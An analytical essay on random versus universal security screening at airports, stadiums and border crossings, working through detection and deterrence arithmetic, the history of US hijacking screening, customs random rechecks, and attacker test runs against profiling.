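# Random screening at security checkpoints: what is gained by checking a fraction of people instead of everyone

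## Checking everyone or checking a sample: the choice and the claim

Random screening means giving a security check to people picked by chance instead of to everyone. Airports, stadiums and border posts use it, mostly alongside other checks that everyone goes through. If staff give a check to three people in ten, how much of the protection of checking everyone do they get?

At a checkpoint, staff check people and their bags for weapons, explosives or other forbidden objects before letting them in. Many checkpoints give everyone a basic check, called primary screening, and give only some people a slower and more thorough one, called secondary screening. According to the National Academies, about 1.5 million passengers a day at US airports in the 1990s sent their carry-on bags through an X-ray machine and walked through a metal detector. Those who set off the alarm then got a hand-held scan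 or a pat-down.

In principle staff could check everyone thoroughly, but the queue would usually be too long. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (Kantor and Roberts, 2025) describes a hypothetical stadium whose metal detectors have two settings. The more sensitive setting takes ten seconds per person and the less sensitive one takes six, because a sensitive detector tends to give more false alarms, which take time to resolve. If the crowd is so large that the gates have only eight seconds per person, the stadium cannot use the more sensitive setting for everyone. Budgets, staffing and the wish not to annoy customers also limit thorough checks.

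Some checks are also harder to impose because they are more intrusive. In the US Justice Department's *Random Searches to Prevent Skyjacking* (1972), a legal opinion for the White House, Mary Lawton expected courts to accept searches of briefcases and purses. She doubted that they would accept pat-downs of every passenger, or of a random selection of them, unless less drastic methods had failed.

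The screening rate, f, is the fraction of people who get a given check. If everyone gets it, the check has full coverage (f = 1); if three people in ten get it, f = 0.3. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the check finds a threat on a person who undergoes it. Either number can be high when the other is low. A walk-through metal detector can screen everyone and still find no plastic explosive, and a careful hand search may find nearly everything on the few people who get it.

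Detection stops an attempt in progress, while deterrence prevents the attempt because the person expects too high a chance of failure or punishment. Kantor and Roberts point out that deterrence makes a venue safer without changing the detection rate, because there are fewer attempts to detect. Deterrence is also much harder to observe. A venue can estimate its detection rate by sending in testers with hidden weapons and counting how many get through, but it has no similar way to count the people who were deterred.

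### Chance, pattern and suspicion

Partial screening, in which staff check only a fraction of people, can be random or predictable. In random screening, people are selected by chance, so nobody can know beforehand whether they will be chosen. In predictable screening, an observer can work out beforehand which people, places or times the check will cover, such as the left-hand lane or the first hour after the gates open.

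Many venues pick every seventh or every tenth person and call this random, but it is predictable. Kantor and Roberts describe how three people could defeat it. One goes through the checkpoint and counts from the far side until she knows the spacing. The other two then swap places in the queue if necessary, so that the one with the weapon is not picked.

Staff discretion also makes selection less random. One security director told the Rutgers team that a supervisor was supposed to pick lanes at random for extra screening, marking them with a red light, but more often ended up taking them in turn. Another said that picking every nth person had led to unintentional profiling. Lawton foresaw that problem in 1972. She warned that if the third or fifth passenger was a child or an elderly person, the clerk might reasonably skip them, and that searches could come to depend on the clerk's whim, with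 some clerks singling out black passengers or "hippies". She suggested choosing flights at random and searching everyone on them.

In selection by assessed risk, staff pick people whose appearance, behaviour or record suggests danger. Staff at one venue, for example, questioned a woman because she wore a winter coat in July; she had a skin condition. Security directors sometimes call this method random because an adversary cannot tell whom the staff will stop, but Kantor and Roberts reject the label. Random selection gives an attacker who looks harmless the same chance of being checked as anyone else, rather than the lower chance he has when staff go by suspicion. It also implies no accusation. Lawton argued that searching a random number of passengers would not humiliate them as a street frisk does, as long as the public knew that the selection was random.

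### From the hijacker profile to "unpredictability"

American airports first selected passengers for screening by assessed risk. In the late 1960s, as hijackings of US airliners rose to a record, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) task force devised a system that *Task force deterrence of air piracy* (Reighard and Dailey, 1978) describes as a behavioural profile combined with a magnetometer, an early metal detector. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Davis* (1973), passengers who fitted the profile usually went through the magnetometer, and those who set it off were then searched. About 1% of passengers fitted the profile, according to the Justice Department, and half of those set off the magnetometer, so the search had a screening rate of at most about 0.005. But even in late 1972, some airports had no screening and others did it sporadically, as *Screening Travelers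 at the Airport to Prevent Hijacking* (Andrews, 1974) notes.

Benjamin Davis, an assistant secretary at the Transportation Department, counted 40 attempts to seize aircraft in the United States in 1969, of which 33 succeeded, and 31 in 1972, of which 10 succeeded (*The Government's Response to Hijacking*, 1973). Successes fell by more than two thirds and attempts by less than a quarter, which looks more like better interception than deterrence. Davis offered the numbers as proof that the programme worked, but they are weak evidence because the government had also begun to put armed marshals on some flights.

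In August 1972 the White House considered adding searches of a random percentage of boarding passengers, and asked the Justice Department whether the constitution allowed them. That autumn two groups of armed fugitives hijacked airliners to Cuba within twelve days of each other, killing an airline employee in the first hijacking and wounding a co-pilot in the second. On 5 December the government ordered checks on every passenger instead of a random percentage. From 5 January 1973 everyone boarding a scheduled airliner had to clear a metal detector, and staff had to inspect every carry-on bag. At airports without a detector, each passenger had to consent to a search.

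Some partial screening may have continued under the new rule. Citing a 1974 law-journal article, Zeballos, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) write in *Why and how unpredictability is implemented in aviation security* that airports also gave a full-body pat-down to a set percentage of passengers, which they regard as an early use of unpredictability. This quota is less certain than the rest of the history, because Davis's account of the order doesn't include it, and both he and Andrews describe pat-downs that followed an alarm the passenger could not clear.

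International rules took up the idea much later. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the standards that member states apply at their airports. It added provisions on random and unpredictable measures in 2010 and a definition of unpredictability in 2014. ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) defines unpredictability as applying security measures "at irregular frequencies, different locations and/or with varying means", within a defined framework, to increase their deterrent effect and efficiency. The definition does not mention chance, so a manager who varies a schedule by hand meets it, even if a patient observer could find the pattern. It also includes the intended benefit as the purpose of the measures, without giving any way to tell whether they achieve it.

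Annex 17 shows where regulators want partial checks. States must have all departing passengers and their cabin bags screened before boarding. They must also use methods that can detect explosives, and where staff do not apply those methods continuously, they must apply them unpredictably.

### Adding a check and replacing one

Lawton had to answer the White House without knowing whether random searches would "supplement or supplant" the profile system. Discussions of random screening often leave this unclear too, although adding random searches to an existing system has little in common with replacing it.

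Adding a random check means that everyone still gets the existing check and some people get a second one. A stadium that searches every bag by hand might also put a random selection of bags through an X-ray machine. Nobody is checked less than before, so the change cannot lower detection unless the extra work distracts the staff or draws them away from the first check. The second check takes more time and labour, and the remaining question is how much the venue gains from it.

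When random screening replaces universal screening, staff give up a quick check of everyone in order to check a sample thoroughly. People outside the sample walk through unchecked, so the thorough check has to catch or deter enough people to make up for this. Lawton doubted that random searches could be as much as 90% effective, the level she imagined for a fully working profile system. Zeballos and colleagues interviewed eight security experts from two European countries and found that airports used unpredictable checks to vary or add to regular measures, but never to replace them. The experts thought replacing regular measures might save money, once someone had proved that it worked.

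Kantor and Roberts's stadium example in effect adds a check for half the visitors, although it looks at first like replacing one check with another. They propose giving a random half of the crowd the ten-second check and the other half the six-second one. This meets the limit of eight seconds on average and, on their assumed figures, raises detection from 75% to 85%. The gain comes from using the two seconds per person that the quick check left spare. Everyone still gets at least the quick check, so the example doesn't support leaving anyone unchecked.

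### The 30% claim

The claim examined here is about adding random screening. It comes from a study of how stadiums and arenas might use randomness, conducted by the CCICADA Center at Rutgers and partly funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The team read the literature, interviewed experts and then surveyed selected venue security directors. Kantor and Roberts reprint the survey's instructions, which open with the claim.

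The directors read that it "is becoming known" that if a venue already does practice A "at 100%", adding practice B "at a 30% level" brings "very little value if it is predictable/avoidable". If B is done randomly, however, it "adds about 30% of whatever benefits practice B offers" and also "increases the deterrent effect".

The survey gave this to its respondents as a premise, and the project did not measure it. The instructions present it as becoming known, but they cite no study and do not identify who knows it. Kantor and Roberts report that they often found a widespread expectation that a procedure was desirable, with little objective support for it and very little use of it at venues. The directors' answers do not supply the missing evidence either. The directors read the claim immediately before scoring about 25 random practices for importance, feasibility and sustainability, so a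 high score may partly repeat the claim.

The claim contains three assertions, any of which could be false even if the others are true. One is that using B on a random 30% of people brings about 30% of its benefit. This is almost simple arithmetic, provided that "benefit" means added benefit, the threats B would stop that the existing checks would have missed or failed to deter. If B would find 50 of every hundred threats but A already finds 40 of those 50, B adds ten when used on everyone and three when used on a random 30%. The arithmetic also assumes that B works as well on a sample as on everybody, and that attackers do not change their behaviour in response.

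The assertion that a predictable 30% is worth very little assumes an attacker who watches the checkpoint, or knows someone who has, and then avoids the check. A person who has forgotten the knife in his bag does not do this, so a predictable check will catch him about as often as a random one. The phrase "predictable/avoidable" also treats two separate properties as one. A check of everyone is predictable but still works, because no one can avoid it. A random check can still be avoidable. Lawton thought random searches of hand luggage alone would be "relatively useless", since the policy would be public and hijackers would carry their weapons on their bodies.

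The claimed extra deterrence is not quantified, and its baseline is unclear. B might deter more people than A does alone, more than the same 30% would if it were predictable, or more than its screening rate would suggest. A random 30% is worth more than 30% of B only in the last case. That would happen if people feared a random check more than the odds of meeting one justified. If they ignored low odds, the value would fall below 30%. One of the experts in the Rutgers study expected that adversaries who could not work out his routine would "move on and look for an easier target". That is deterrence for his venue, but the public may gain nothing from such displacement, the shift of an attempt to another place, time or method.

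## How much a random sample detects

If a checkpoint checks a random fraction f of people, and a check finds a weapon with probability p, an attacker's attempt fails with probability f × p. If p is 0.9, checking everyone stops 90% of attempts, and checking a random 30% of people stops 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. The second figure is 30% of the first for any value of p, as long as p does not change when staff check fewer people. The Rutgers team could therefore present the 30% claim to security directors without naming practice B.

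Random checks stop few attempts, however, if each check often misses weapons or explosives. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, cite undercover tests at 15 US airports in 2003, in which screeners repeatedly failed to detect them. If a check detects only 20% of threats (p = 0.2), checking a random 30% of people stops 6% of attempts, and checking everyone stops 20%.

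### What the second check adds to the first

The proportional rule applies to a check's added benefit, which can be much smaller than what the check finds on its own. Suppose the existing check A finds 75% of weapons and a new check B, working independently of A, finds 80%. Of every 100 weapons, A misses 25, and B would find 20 of those. Using B on everyone therefore adds 20 percentage points to total detection, while using it on a random 30% of people adds 6, raising the total from 75% to 81%. Taking 30% of B's own 80% would wrongly predict a gain of 24 points, four times the actual gain.

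Assuming that the two searches miss things independently often overstates what the second one adds. Someone who has hidden a knife well enough to get past one search probably has a better chance of getting past the next. If B finds only 40% of what A missed, it adds 10 percentage points to detection when everyone goes through it and 3 when a random 30% do. If B finds only what A already finds, it adds nothing at any screening rate. The overlap also depends on the weapon. A metal detector does not detect plastic explosive, so every plastic bomb that an explosives test finds is an added detection.

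In Martonosi and Barnett's formula, everyone goes through primary screening, which finds a weapon with probability p₁. Primary and secondary screening together find it with probability p₂. If staff pick a random share r of people for secondary screening, an attempt to carry a weapon through fails with probability p₁ + r(p₂ − p₁). Random selection therefore adds nothing when p₂ equals p₁. This has happened in practice. Airport staff gave several of the September 11 hijackers extra scrutiny and stopped none of them, and secondary screening at the time did not look for the box cutters they apparently used.

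With Martonosi and Barnett's illustrative figures, p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.85, secondary screening of everyone raises detection by 65 percentage points, and secondary screening of a random 30% raises it by 19.5. The formula can also be used to compare other ways of spending the money. Improving primary screening by ten points raises detection by ten points if the improvement carries over to people who get both checks. Improving only the secondary check by ten points raises detection by three points when a random 30% of people receive it. Martonosi and Barnett tentatively conclude that better screening of every passenger might do more than better selection of a few. Their example is replacing metal detectors with machines that also detect plastic explosives.

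### Mixing a quick check with a thorough one

The 85% detection rate that Kantor and Roberts calculated for their stadium is the average of a thorough ten-second check, which finds 95% of weapons, and a quick six-second check, which finds 75%. Compared with giving everyone the quick check, giving half the crowd the thorough one cuts missed weapons from 25% to 15%, a 40% reduction. Each extra second of average screening time adds five percentage points of detection, so a stadium with nine seconds per person could give three quarters of the crowd the thorough check and find 90% of weapons.

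Detection and cost both average out over the people checked. Kantor and Boros point out in *Deceptive Detection* that any mix of two checks therefore lies on the straight line between them on a graph of cost against detection. Doing nothing is also a point on that graph, with zero cost and zero detection. When a venue cannot afford a check for everyone, the best plan is to give it to as many people as the budget allows and leave the rest unchecked.

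When a checkpoint has two checks to choose from, sampling with the weaker one may find more weapons. Suppose the stadium had only three seconds of staff time per person. It could give the thorough check to a random 30% of the crowd and find 28.5% of weapons, or give the quick check to a random half and find 37.5%, because the quick check finds more per second. With eight seconds per person, giving the thorough check to a random 80% and no check to the rest would find 76%. That is barely more than the quick check finds when everyone gets it, which takes only six seconds per person, and nine points less than the mix of the two checks finds.

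The 85% depends on visitors not choosing their own lane. Kantor and Roberts expect that visitors who could choose would notice the longer queue at the thorough lane and avoid it. An attacker who did so would face the 75% check every time. They suggest sending people to lanes by a random signal, or letting a network change the detectors' settings without screeners or visitors knowing.

They also warn that laboratory detection rates overstate detection at a gate. Noise, sunlight and distraction may cause staff to miss perhaps 15% of a machine's alarms. If so, the quick check would find about 64% of weapons and the mix about 72%, and the gain from mixing would shrink from ten points to eight and a half. The assumed times may also be wrong. Where the queue moves only as fast as people can empty and refill their pockets, a venue may be able to use the sensitive setting for everyone without delay,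 and would then have no reason to mix.

### Several trips and several people

The rule f × p describes one person making one attempt, but smugglers come back and attackers can come in groups. In these cases, the benefit of screening a random 30% of people can be far from 30% of the benefit of screening everyone, as the table shows for f = 0.3 and p = 0.9.

| What staff need to do | Everyone checked | Random 30% checked | Share of the benefit kept |
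|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one person on one attempt | 90% | 27% | 30% |
| Catch a smuggler at least once in five trips | almost 100% | 79% | 79% |
| Stop at least one of two people who try at once | 99% | 47% | 47% |
| Stop both of two people who try at once | 81% | 7% | 9% |

The smuggler gets through a single trip with probability 0.73 and through five in a row with probability 0.73⁵, or about 21%, so staff have a 79% chance of catching him at least once. This overstates how well the sample works, because it ignores what he brought in before staff caught him. If he keeps going until they do, he completes 2.7 trips on average, compared with 0.1 under full coverage. The calculation also holds only if an arrest ends the smuggling. If his employers hire someone else, they lose 27% of their loads to the random check and 90% to the full one, so their losses are again proportional to the share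 of people checked.

When two people try at once, the chance of stopping their plan depends on what it requires. If it needs both of them inside, staff have to stop at least one, and the random check does so 47% of the time. If one armed person inside is enough, staff have to stop both, which happens about 7% of the time (0.27²). Staff might do better if finding the first weapon led them to close the gates before the second person got through.

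The chance of stopping attackers also depends on how staff draw the sample. If airlines followed Lawton's suggestion and searched everyone on a random 30% of flights, staff would stop both of two attackers on the same flight with probability 0.3 × 0.81 = 24%, more than three times the figure for picking passengers one by one. Searching whole flights is therefore better if either attacker could carry out the attack alone. But staff would stop at least one of the two only 30% of the time, instead of 47%, so this method is worse if the attack needs both.

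### Predictable and avoidable

These figures assume that the attacker does not know who will be checked. An attacker who can predict a check lowers them only if he can also avoid it. Let w be the share of attackers due for a check who foresee it and can avoid it. A predictable check at screening rate f then stops (1 − w) × f × p of attempts. With f = 0.3 and p = 0.9, it stops 27% if none of them avoid the check, the same as a random check. It stops 13.5% if half avoid it and none if all do. The claim that a predictable 30% has "very little value" amounts to saying that w is close to one.

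A screening rule announced in advance keeps its value only if an attacker cannot change whether he is selected and nobody can take his place. If a stadium announces that it will search everyone whose ticket number ends in 0, 1 or 2, a lone attacker with one ticket in his own name cannot change his number. Three in ten such attackers will be searched or stay at home, so about 30% of the benefit remains, even though the other seven know they are safe. A group that holds several tickets will send a member who will not be searched, and the benefit falls to zero.

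People can avoid a random check if staff make the draw too early. Suppose staff pick a lane at random when the gates open and mark it with a light. For the rest of the evening, anyone who sees the light can join another queue. The draw has to happen once people can no longer change lanes or turn back.

Random screening should also be unpredictable to staff, since an attacker may have an accomplice among them. Kantor and Roberts note that a fixed schedule for random measures leaves a venue vulnerable to insiders. To fix this, they describe a system where managers prepare a set of plans, draw one at random and hand it out only when the shift begins.

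Picking every nth person gives a screening rate of 1/n, and Kantor and Roberts found that staff can easily apply the rule and explain it to the people they stop. It works as well as random selection against people who ignore the pattern, but someone who counts can tell in advance whether they will be checked.

Selecting each person by a separate random draw, with probability 1/n, takes the same work on average as checking every nth person, and people can't predict who will be picked by counting. If the probability is 1/10 and 1,000 people arrive, the draws will pick an average of 100 people, and usually between about 80 and 120. They will sometimes pick several people in a row, so the venue needs enough staff for the busy stretches.

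Guards who are asked to be spontaneous tend to fall into patterns, like the supervisor who took the lanes in turn, so they can't replace a random draw. They may also skip checks under pressure from a crowd, which an observer can see too. Kantor and Roberts suggest using a device to make the draw, such as a counter hidden in the metal detector or a mat that shows a random number when a visitor steps on it. None of the experts they consulted had used the mat.

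### The people chance leaves out

Random selection can also leave some people unchecked for years. Kantor and Roberts describe a federal agency that recommends repeating the background checks of a random 10% of employees every year. The agency infers that this will cover everyone in ten years. But each employee has a 90% chance of not being selected each year, and 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. Out of 1,000 employees, about 349 will have had no new check after ten years, while others will have had two or three. Checking a random half of the staff each year would cost five times as much, and a quarter of employees would still be unchecked after two years.

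An employer could close the gap by putting all the names in random order and working through the list over ten years. Everyone would then get one check, at no extra cost. But an employee checked in the first year would know that nobody will check him again for years, so the employer could reserve a few checks each year for people it has already checked.

Checkpoint staff usually have no list of people to work through. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, therefore treats selection as sampling with replacement, in which every draw is from the whole population. Finding one wrongdoer among 1,000 people takes an average of about 500 checks with a list and 1,000 when staff draw from everyone each time.

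Press also found that checking people in proportion to their probability of being the wrongdoer takes as many checks on average as ignoring those probabilities. Among 1,000 people, staff still need 1,000 checks on average, because they keep checking the same suspicious but innocent people. The best plan is to select people in proportion to the square root of the probability, so that someone a hundred times as likely to be the wrongdoer is checked ten times as often. If ten of the 1,000 people together account for half the total probability, this cuts the average to about 600 checks.

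Kantor and Roberts doubt that this matters for stadiums, because anyone could become a threat at any time. Press's model has one fixed wrongdoer whom a single check reveals. That fits a criminal record, which stays in the file until somebody looks. But last month's search of a visitor reveals little about whether he is carrying a weapon today, so searching him again is not a waste. The 35% gap is therefore a serious flaw in a scheme for background checks but much less serious at a gate.

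### Random rechecks as a measurement

A small random sample can be useful even when it stops almost nobody, because it shows how much the ordinary inspection misses. Staff search a random sample of the people the ordinary inspection has cleared. Since every cleared person had the same chance of selection, the violation rate in the sample estimates the rate among everyone cleared.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used random searches to estimate the share of major violations that its officers caught. *Land Ports of Entry*, a 2019 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the programme, called COMPEX (Compliance Examination). A computer picked vehicles at random from those that officers had cleared, and officers then searched them by a standard procedure. CBP multiplied the rate of major violations in this sample by the number of travellers who had not been sent for a secondary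 inspection, which gave an estimate of the violations missed. It added the violations that officers had found in the normal way to get an estimated total. The interception rate was the share of this total that officers had found.

When violations are rare, a compliance rate is a poor measure of how well inspectors catch them. At a hypothetical port, officers clear a million vehicles and find 200 major violations in the ones they inspect. They then recheck 10,000 of the cleared vehicles at random and find eight more. That implies about 800 missed violations among the million, so the officers caught 200 of about 1,000, an interception rate of 20%. Yet about 99.9% of the vehicles complied with the law. From 2015 to 2018 CBP published estimated compliance rates of over 99% for private vehicles but kept the interception rate confidential.

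GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) gives older, public estimates of interception rates from the Customs Service, which ran COMPEX at the time and sampled about 12,000 passengers a year at each large port. In fiscal 2000, Customs estimated that it caught 15.3% of serious violations at land ports and 20.4% at airports. It also estimated that, at airports, inspections based on intelligence or an officer's suspicion were 15.6 times more effective than random ones.

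If "effective" means violations found per inspection, the two airport figures imply that officers inspected only about 1.6% of passengers. A random sample would have had to include about a fifth of passengers to catch as many violators. Random selection was therefore a poor way to find contraband, although it was the only way to find out that officers missed four violations in five. Officers may not have the same advantage over random selection when looking for terrorists, since Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the limited information on past terrorists helps much in recognising future ones.

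These estimates depend on the quality of the sampling, and GAO had doubts about it after visiting Los Angeles airport and the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego. One inspector watched two lines of passengers and always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, officers gave a selected vehicle a brief look, apparently without interviewing the occupants or running the required computer checks. The programme also left out pedestrians and bus passengers there, about a third of the port's international travellers. Brief rechecks miss violations, which makes the ordinary inspection look better than it is. Always picking from the same line could bias the estimates in either direction.

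Some of these faults lasted. By fiscal 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* (2014), CBP was rechecking about 184,000 air passengers and 456,000 vehicles a year. Computers chose the vehicles, but managers and senior officers still picked the air passengers by hand. Some ports reportedly suspended the rechecks at certain times to shorten the queues, so people who crossed then had no chance of being selected.

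Even with samples of this size, rare violations remained hard to measure. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of violations found than on the number of people searched. In the invented port, eight finds are compatible with a true average of about 3.5 to 16, which puts the interception rate between 11% and 37%. CBP decided against extending COMPEX to commercial vehicles, partly because violations there are less frequent and a usable estimate would have required searching many more vehicles. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the sample was also too small to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through official crossings. COMPEX is not running in fiscal 2026, and officials do not know when it will resume.

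Kantor and Roberts calculate how much a random sample finds at a stadium, where the crowd is much smaller than at the border. Suppose visitors bring about 30 forbidden items to an event and the gates find 70% of them, so that nine get through. If the venue then searches a random 10% of the people it has cleared, and finds everything they carry, it will find 0.9 items on average.

The result from a single event is close to useless. The second search has a 39% chance of finding nothing, in which case the venue would conclude that its gates had caught everything. If the search found one item, the venue would estimate that the gates had missed ten and had a detection rate of 68%. If it found two, the estimates would be twenty missed items and a rate of 51%. Pooling the results of 40 similar events would narrow the estimated rate to roughly 64% to 78%, if neither the gates nor the visitors changed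 between events.

Sending testers through with hidden weapons gives a faster estimate of the detection rate, but unlike the random recheck, it cannot be used to estimate how many real weapons visitors bring. Neither method counts weapons that a thorough second search would also miss.

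## Deterrence thresholds and test runs

The f × p rule gives the share of attempts that staff stop, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts. An attacker who expects to fail may not try at all, and Martonosi and Barnett's model includes that decision. They built it to study a computer system that US airports introduced in the late 1990s to select risky passengers for extra screening, but it also works for random selection alone.

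### From the chance of success to the decision to try

The model follows one attacker with a weapon. The computer labels him high-risk with probability C and sends him to secondary screening. If it doesn't, staff may still pick him at random, with probability r. He therefore gets secondary screening with probability C + (1 − C)r. As before, p₁ is the detection probability of primary screening alone and p₂ that of primary and secondary screening together. His chance of boarding with the weapon is

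s = (1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂)

An attacker's chance of success is the chance that he gets only the primary check and passes it, plus the chance that he gets both checks and passes them. Martonosi and Barnett count him as successful once he is on board.

The attacker stays away if his chance of success, s, is below his deterrence threshold, T, the lowest chance at which he will still try. In her doctoral thesis, *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, Martonosi (2005) explains this by weighing gains against losses. If the attacker gains V from success and loses K from failure, he tries when sV is greater than (1 − s)K, so T = K/(V + K). If the gain and loss are equal, he needs a 50% chance. If the gain is three times the loss, he needs only 25%.

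Nobody has measured T for terrorists. Martonosi and Barnett assume that it varies between groups and is equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%. They cite a RAND report as evidence that terrorist groups fear a humiliating failure, which suggests that T is not close to zero. They also think these groups are too sophisticated to expect certain success, so T should not be close to 100% either.

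In the main example, the computer recognises half of all attackers (C = 0.5), nobody is picked at random (r = 0), p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.5. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. If attackers' thresholds are spread evenly from 25% to 75%, 80% of them have a threshold below 65% and go ahead. Since 65% of those succeed, 52% of all would-be attackers carry out an attack.

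Suppose that better primary screening raises the share of attempts foiled from 35% to 40%. The chance of success falls to 60%, only 70% of would-be attackers still go ahead, and successful attacks fall by ten points to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If everyone had kept trying, they would have fallen by only five points. The size of this deterrent effect depends on guesses, however. Martonosi and Barnett chose low detection rates partly because the published tests, in which screeners found about 80% of certain items, did not cover plastic explosives.

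The value of C is just as uncertain. On 11 September 2001 the computer flagged six of the 19 hijackers, or 32%, and staff picked three more because of problems with their travel documents. At that time a flag led only to a check of the passenger's hold luggage. If, as Martonosi reports, the system selected about 15% of all passengers, random selection would have flagged about three of the 19, roughly half as many as the computer did. An earlier study implied that C was 90% to 96%, but Martonosi notes that the study's published values were altered versions of classified ones.

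### The 30% claim with deterrence included

When C is zero, selection is purely random, and we can use the model to test the claim that checking a random 30% of people gives about 30% of the benefit. The table keeps p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.5 and the same spread of thresholds. The last column compares the fall in successful attacks with the fall when everyone gets the secondary check.

| Share picked at random | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attackers who still try | Attackers who succeed | Share of full benefit |
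|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| One sixth | 75% | 100% | 75% | 9% |
| 30% | 71% | 92% | 65% | 27% |
| 50% | 65% | 80% | 52% | 51% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Checking a random 30% of people gives about 27% of the benefit of checking everyone, close to what the Rutgers team told the directors. The benefit from detection falls to exactly 30%, because the sample lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds by nine percentage points and the full check lowers it by thirty. The benefit from deterrence falls further, because the sample keeps 8% of attackers away, about a sixth of the 50% who stay away when everyone is checked.

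The first checks deter nobody, because no attacker in this example requires more than a 75% chance of success, and random selection only lowers the chance to 75% when staff check one person in six. Below that rate, checks work only by detection. Each increase above it deters more attackers, and once staff check more than about 44% of people, they gain a slightly larger share of the benefit of checking everyone than the share of people they check.

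An attacker who can predict and avoid the 30% keeps his 80% chance, which is above every threshold in the example. A check that everyone can predict and avoid therefore adds neither detection nor deterrence.

The 27% depends heavily on how good the secondary check is. If p₂ is 0.85 instead of 0.5, checking a random 30% of people lowers the chance of success to 60.5%. Of all potential attackers, 71% still try and 43% succeed. Checking everyone would lower the chance to 15%, which is too low for any of them to try. The random 30% therefore gives 46% of the full benefit. Checking about 85% of people would also stop every attack, because it lowers the chance of success to the lowest threshold in the example.

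If all attackers have the same threshold, the effect of deterrence is all or nothing. With the original figures there are three possible results:

- If T is below 50%, neither the sample nor the full check deters anyone, and the sample gives exactly 30% of the benefit.
- If T is between 50% and 71%, the full check deters everyone and the sample deters nobody. The sample cuts successful attacks by nine points out of a possible eighty, or 11% of the benefit.
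- If T is between 71% and 80%, the sample deters everyone, so it gives the whole benefit.

An attacker gives up once the screening rate reaches (1 − p₁ − T)/(p₂ − p₁). For T = 70%, this is one third, so screening 30% of people deters nobody and screening 34% deters everyone. A security director who doesn't know T can't tell whether the venue's screening rate is high enough to deter an attack. In these calculations the attacker knows the screening rate and the detection probabilities, so a random check deters him only by lowering his chance of success. Any extra fear that randomness causes would have to be added separately.

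To work around the lack of data, Martonosi averaged results over a large grid of possible values for C, r, p₁, p₂ and T, for a group of five terrorists. As the share of low-risk passengers picked at random rose from zero to 20%, the average chance of a successful attack fell from about 38% to about 31%. She concluded that random screening has little influence at the rates passengers would tolerate, which she capped at 20%. The effect was larger where secondary screening was much better than primary. Her average gives equal weight to every combination of values, however implausible, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

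### Learning from a harmless trip

A test run is a harmless pass through a checkpoint, made to learn how it selects people. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss 2002), a paper written for an MIT course, argues that test runs are a serious problem for selection by assessed risk, because passengers can tell when staff have singled them out. The software executive Charles Simonyi, for example, realized he was being singled out when security staff unpacked his carry-on bags on trip after trip. A terrorist group can send members on flights without weapons until it finds one who repeatedly gets through without extra attention, and then send him with the weapon.

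Chakrabarti and Strauss suppose that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If staff pick all of them at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of a thorough search, whatever he has learned beforehand. If a computer picks 6% by profile and staff pick 2% at random, an attacker who knows that the computer does not flag him has only a 2% chance. Assuming that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and the basic check 25%, staff would catch 29% of attackers under random selection and 26% of those who know the profile does not flag them.

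The gap is only three points because so few passengers get a thorough search in either case. Raising the catch rate of the basic check from 25% to 40% would do much more, lifting the total under random selection from 29% to 43%.

Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated the strategy with a limited number of test runs, since a real group can make only so many. In each run the computer ranked the test passenger against 75 innocent ones and flagged those with the highest scores. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each set of assumptions. Four unflagged test runs made the profile worse than random selection, and six made it useless. This was true even when the terrorists' average risk score was 70 out of 100 and everyone else's was 20. A better profile makes unflagged members rarer, but the group still needs to find only one of them.

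Test runs cannot show a group which of its members will avoid a search if selection is random, because each draw is independent of the last. Someone who has passed ten times without a search is as likely as anyone else to be searched the eleventh time. A group could still use many test runs to estimate the search rate. If staff search its members on six of twenty trips, the rate is probably near 30%, and the group can compare that with the rate that would deter it.

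### When a test run discourages

Martonosi and Barnett replied that a test run may also lower an attacker's estimate of his chance of success. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being labelled high-risk, nobody is picked at random, p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.85 and T is 25%. If he attacks without a test run, he succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%. That is above his threshold, so he attacks.

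If he makes a test run first, there is a 60% chance that staff give him secondary screening. He then knows that a real attempt would have only a 15% chance of success, and he gives up. There is a 40% chance that they don't, and then he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Overall he succeeds 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. This is nine points lower than without a test run, when he would sometimes have attacked without knowing that he was labelled high-risk and still got through.

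This result depends on the 25% threshold. The next table varies the threshold, T, and keeps the other figures the same. It assumes that the attacker loses nothing by making a test run.

| Attacker's threshold | Successful attacks without a test run | Successful attacks with a test run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41% to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

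An attacker with a threshold of 50% would stay away if he had to guess, because 41% is below his threshold. A test run gives him a 40% chance of learning that he is in the clear, in which case he attacks. In Martonosi and Barnett's other example, where thresholds are spread from 25% to 75%, free test runs raise successful attacks from 13% to 32%. Their reply is correct for attackers who would have gone ahead anyway, but test runs also encourage attackers whom the system would otherwise have deterred.

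Martonosi proves that a lone attacker never raises his chance of success by making a test run. The proof assumes that he makes the test run only if his overall chance of passing it and then succeeding is above T. In the table's third row, that chance is 32%, so under her rule he gives up before the test run. But she also treats the cost of test flights as negligible, and an attacker who can find out at almost no cost whether he is in the clear has no reason to give up before he knows.

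Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a group has as many members as it needs and that the computer rates each one independently, so flagging five members doesn't change the sixth's chance of being flagged. Martonosi and Barnett doubt both assumptions. Groups may be small, and if intelligence services can connect their members, the computer would be more likely to flag the others after flagging one.

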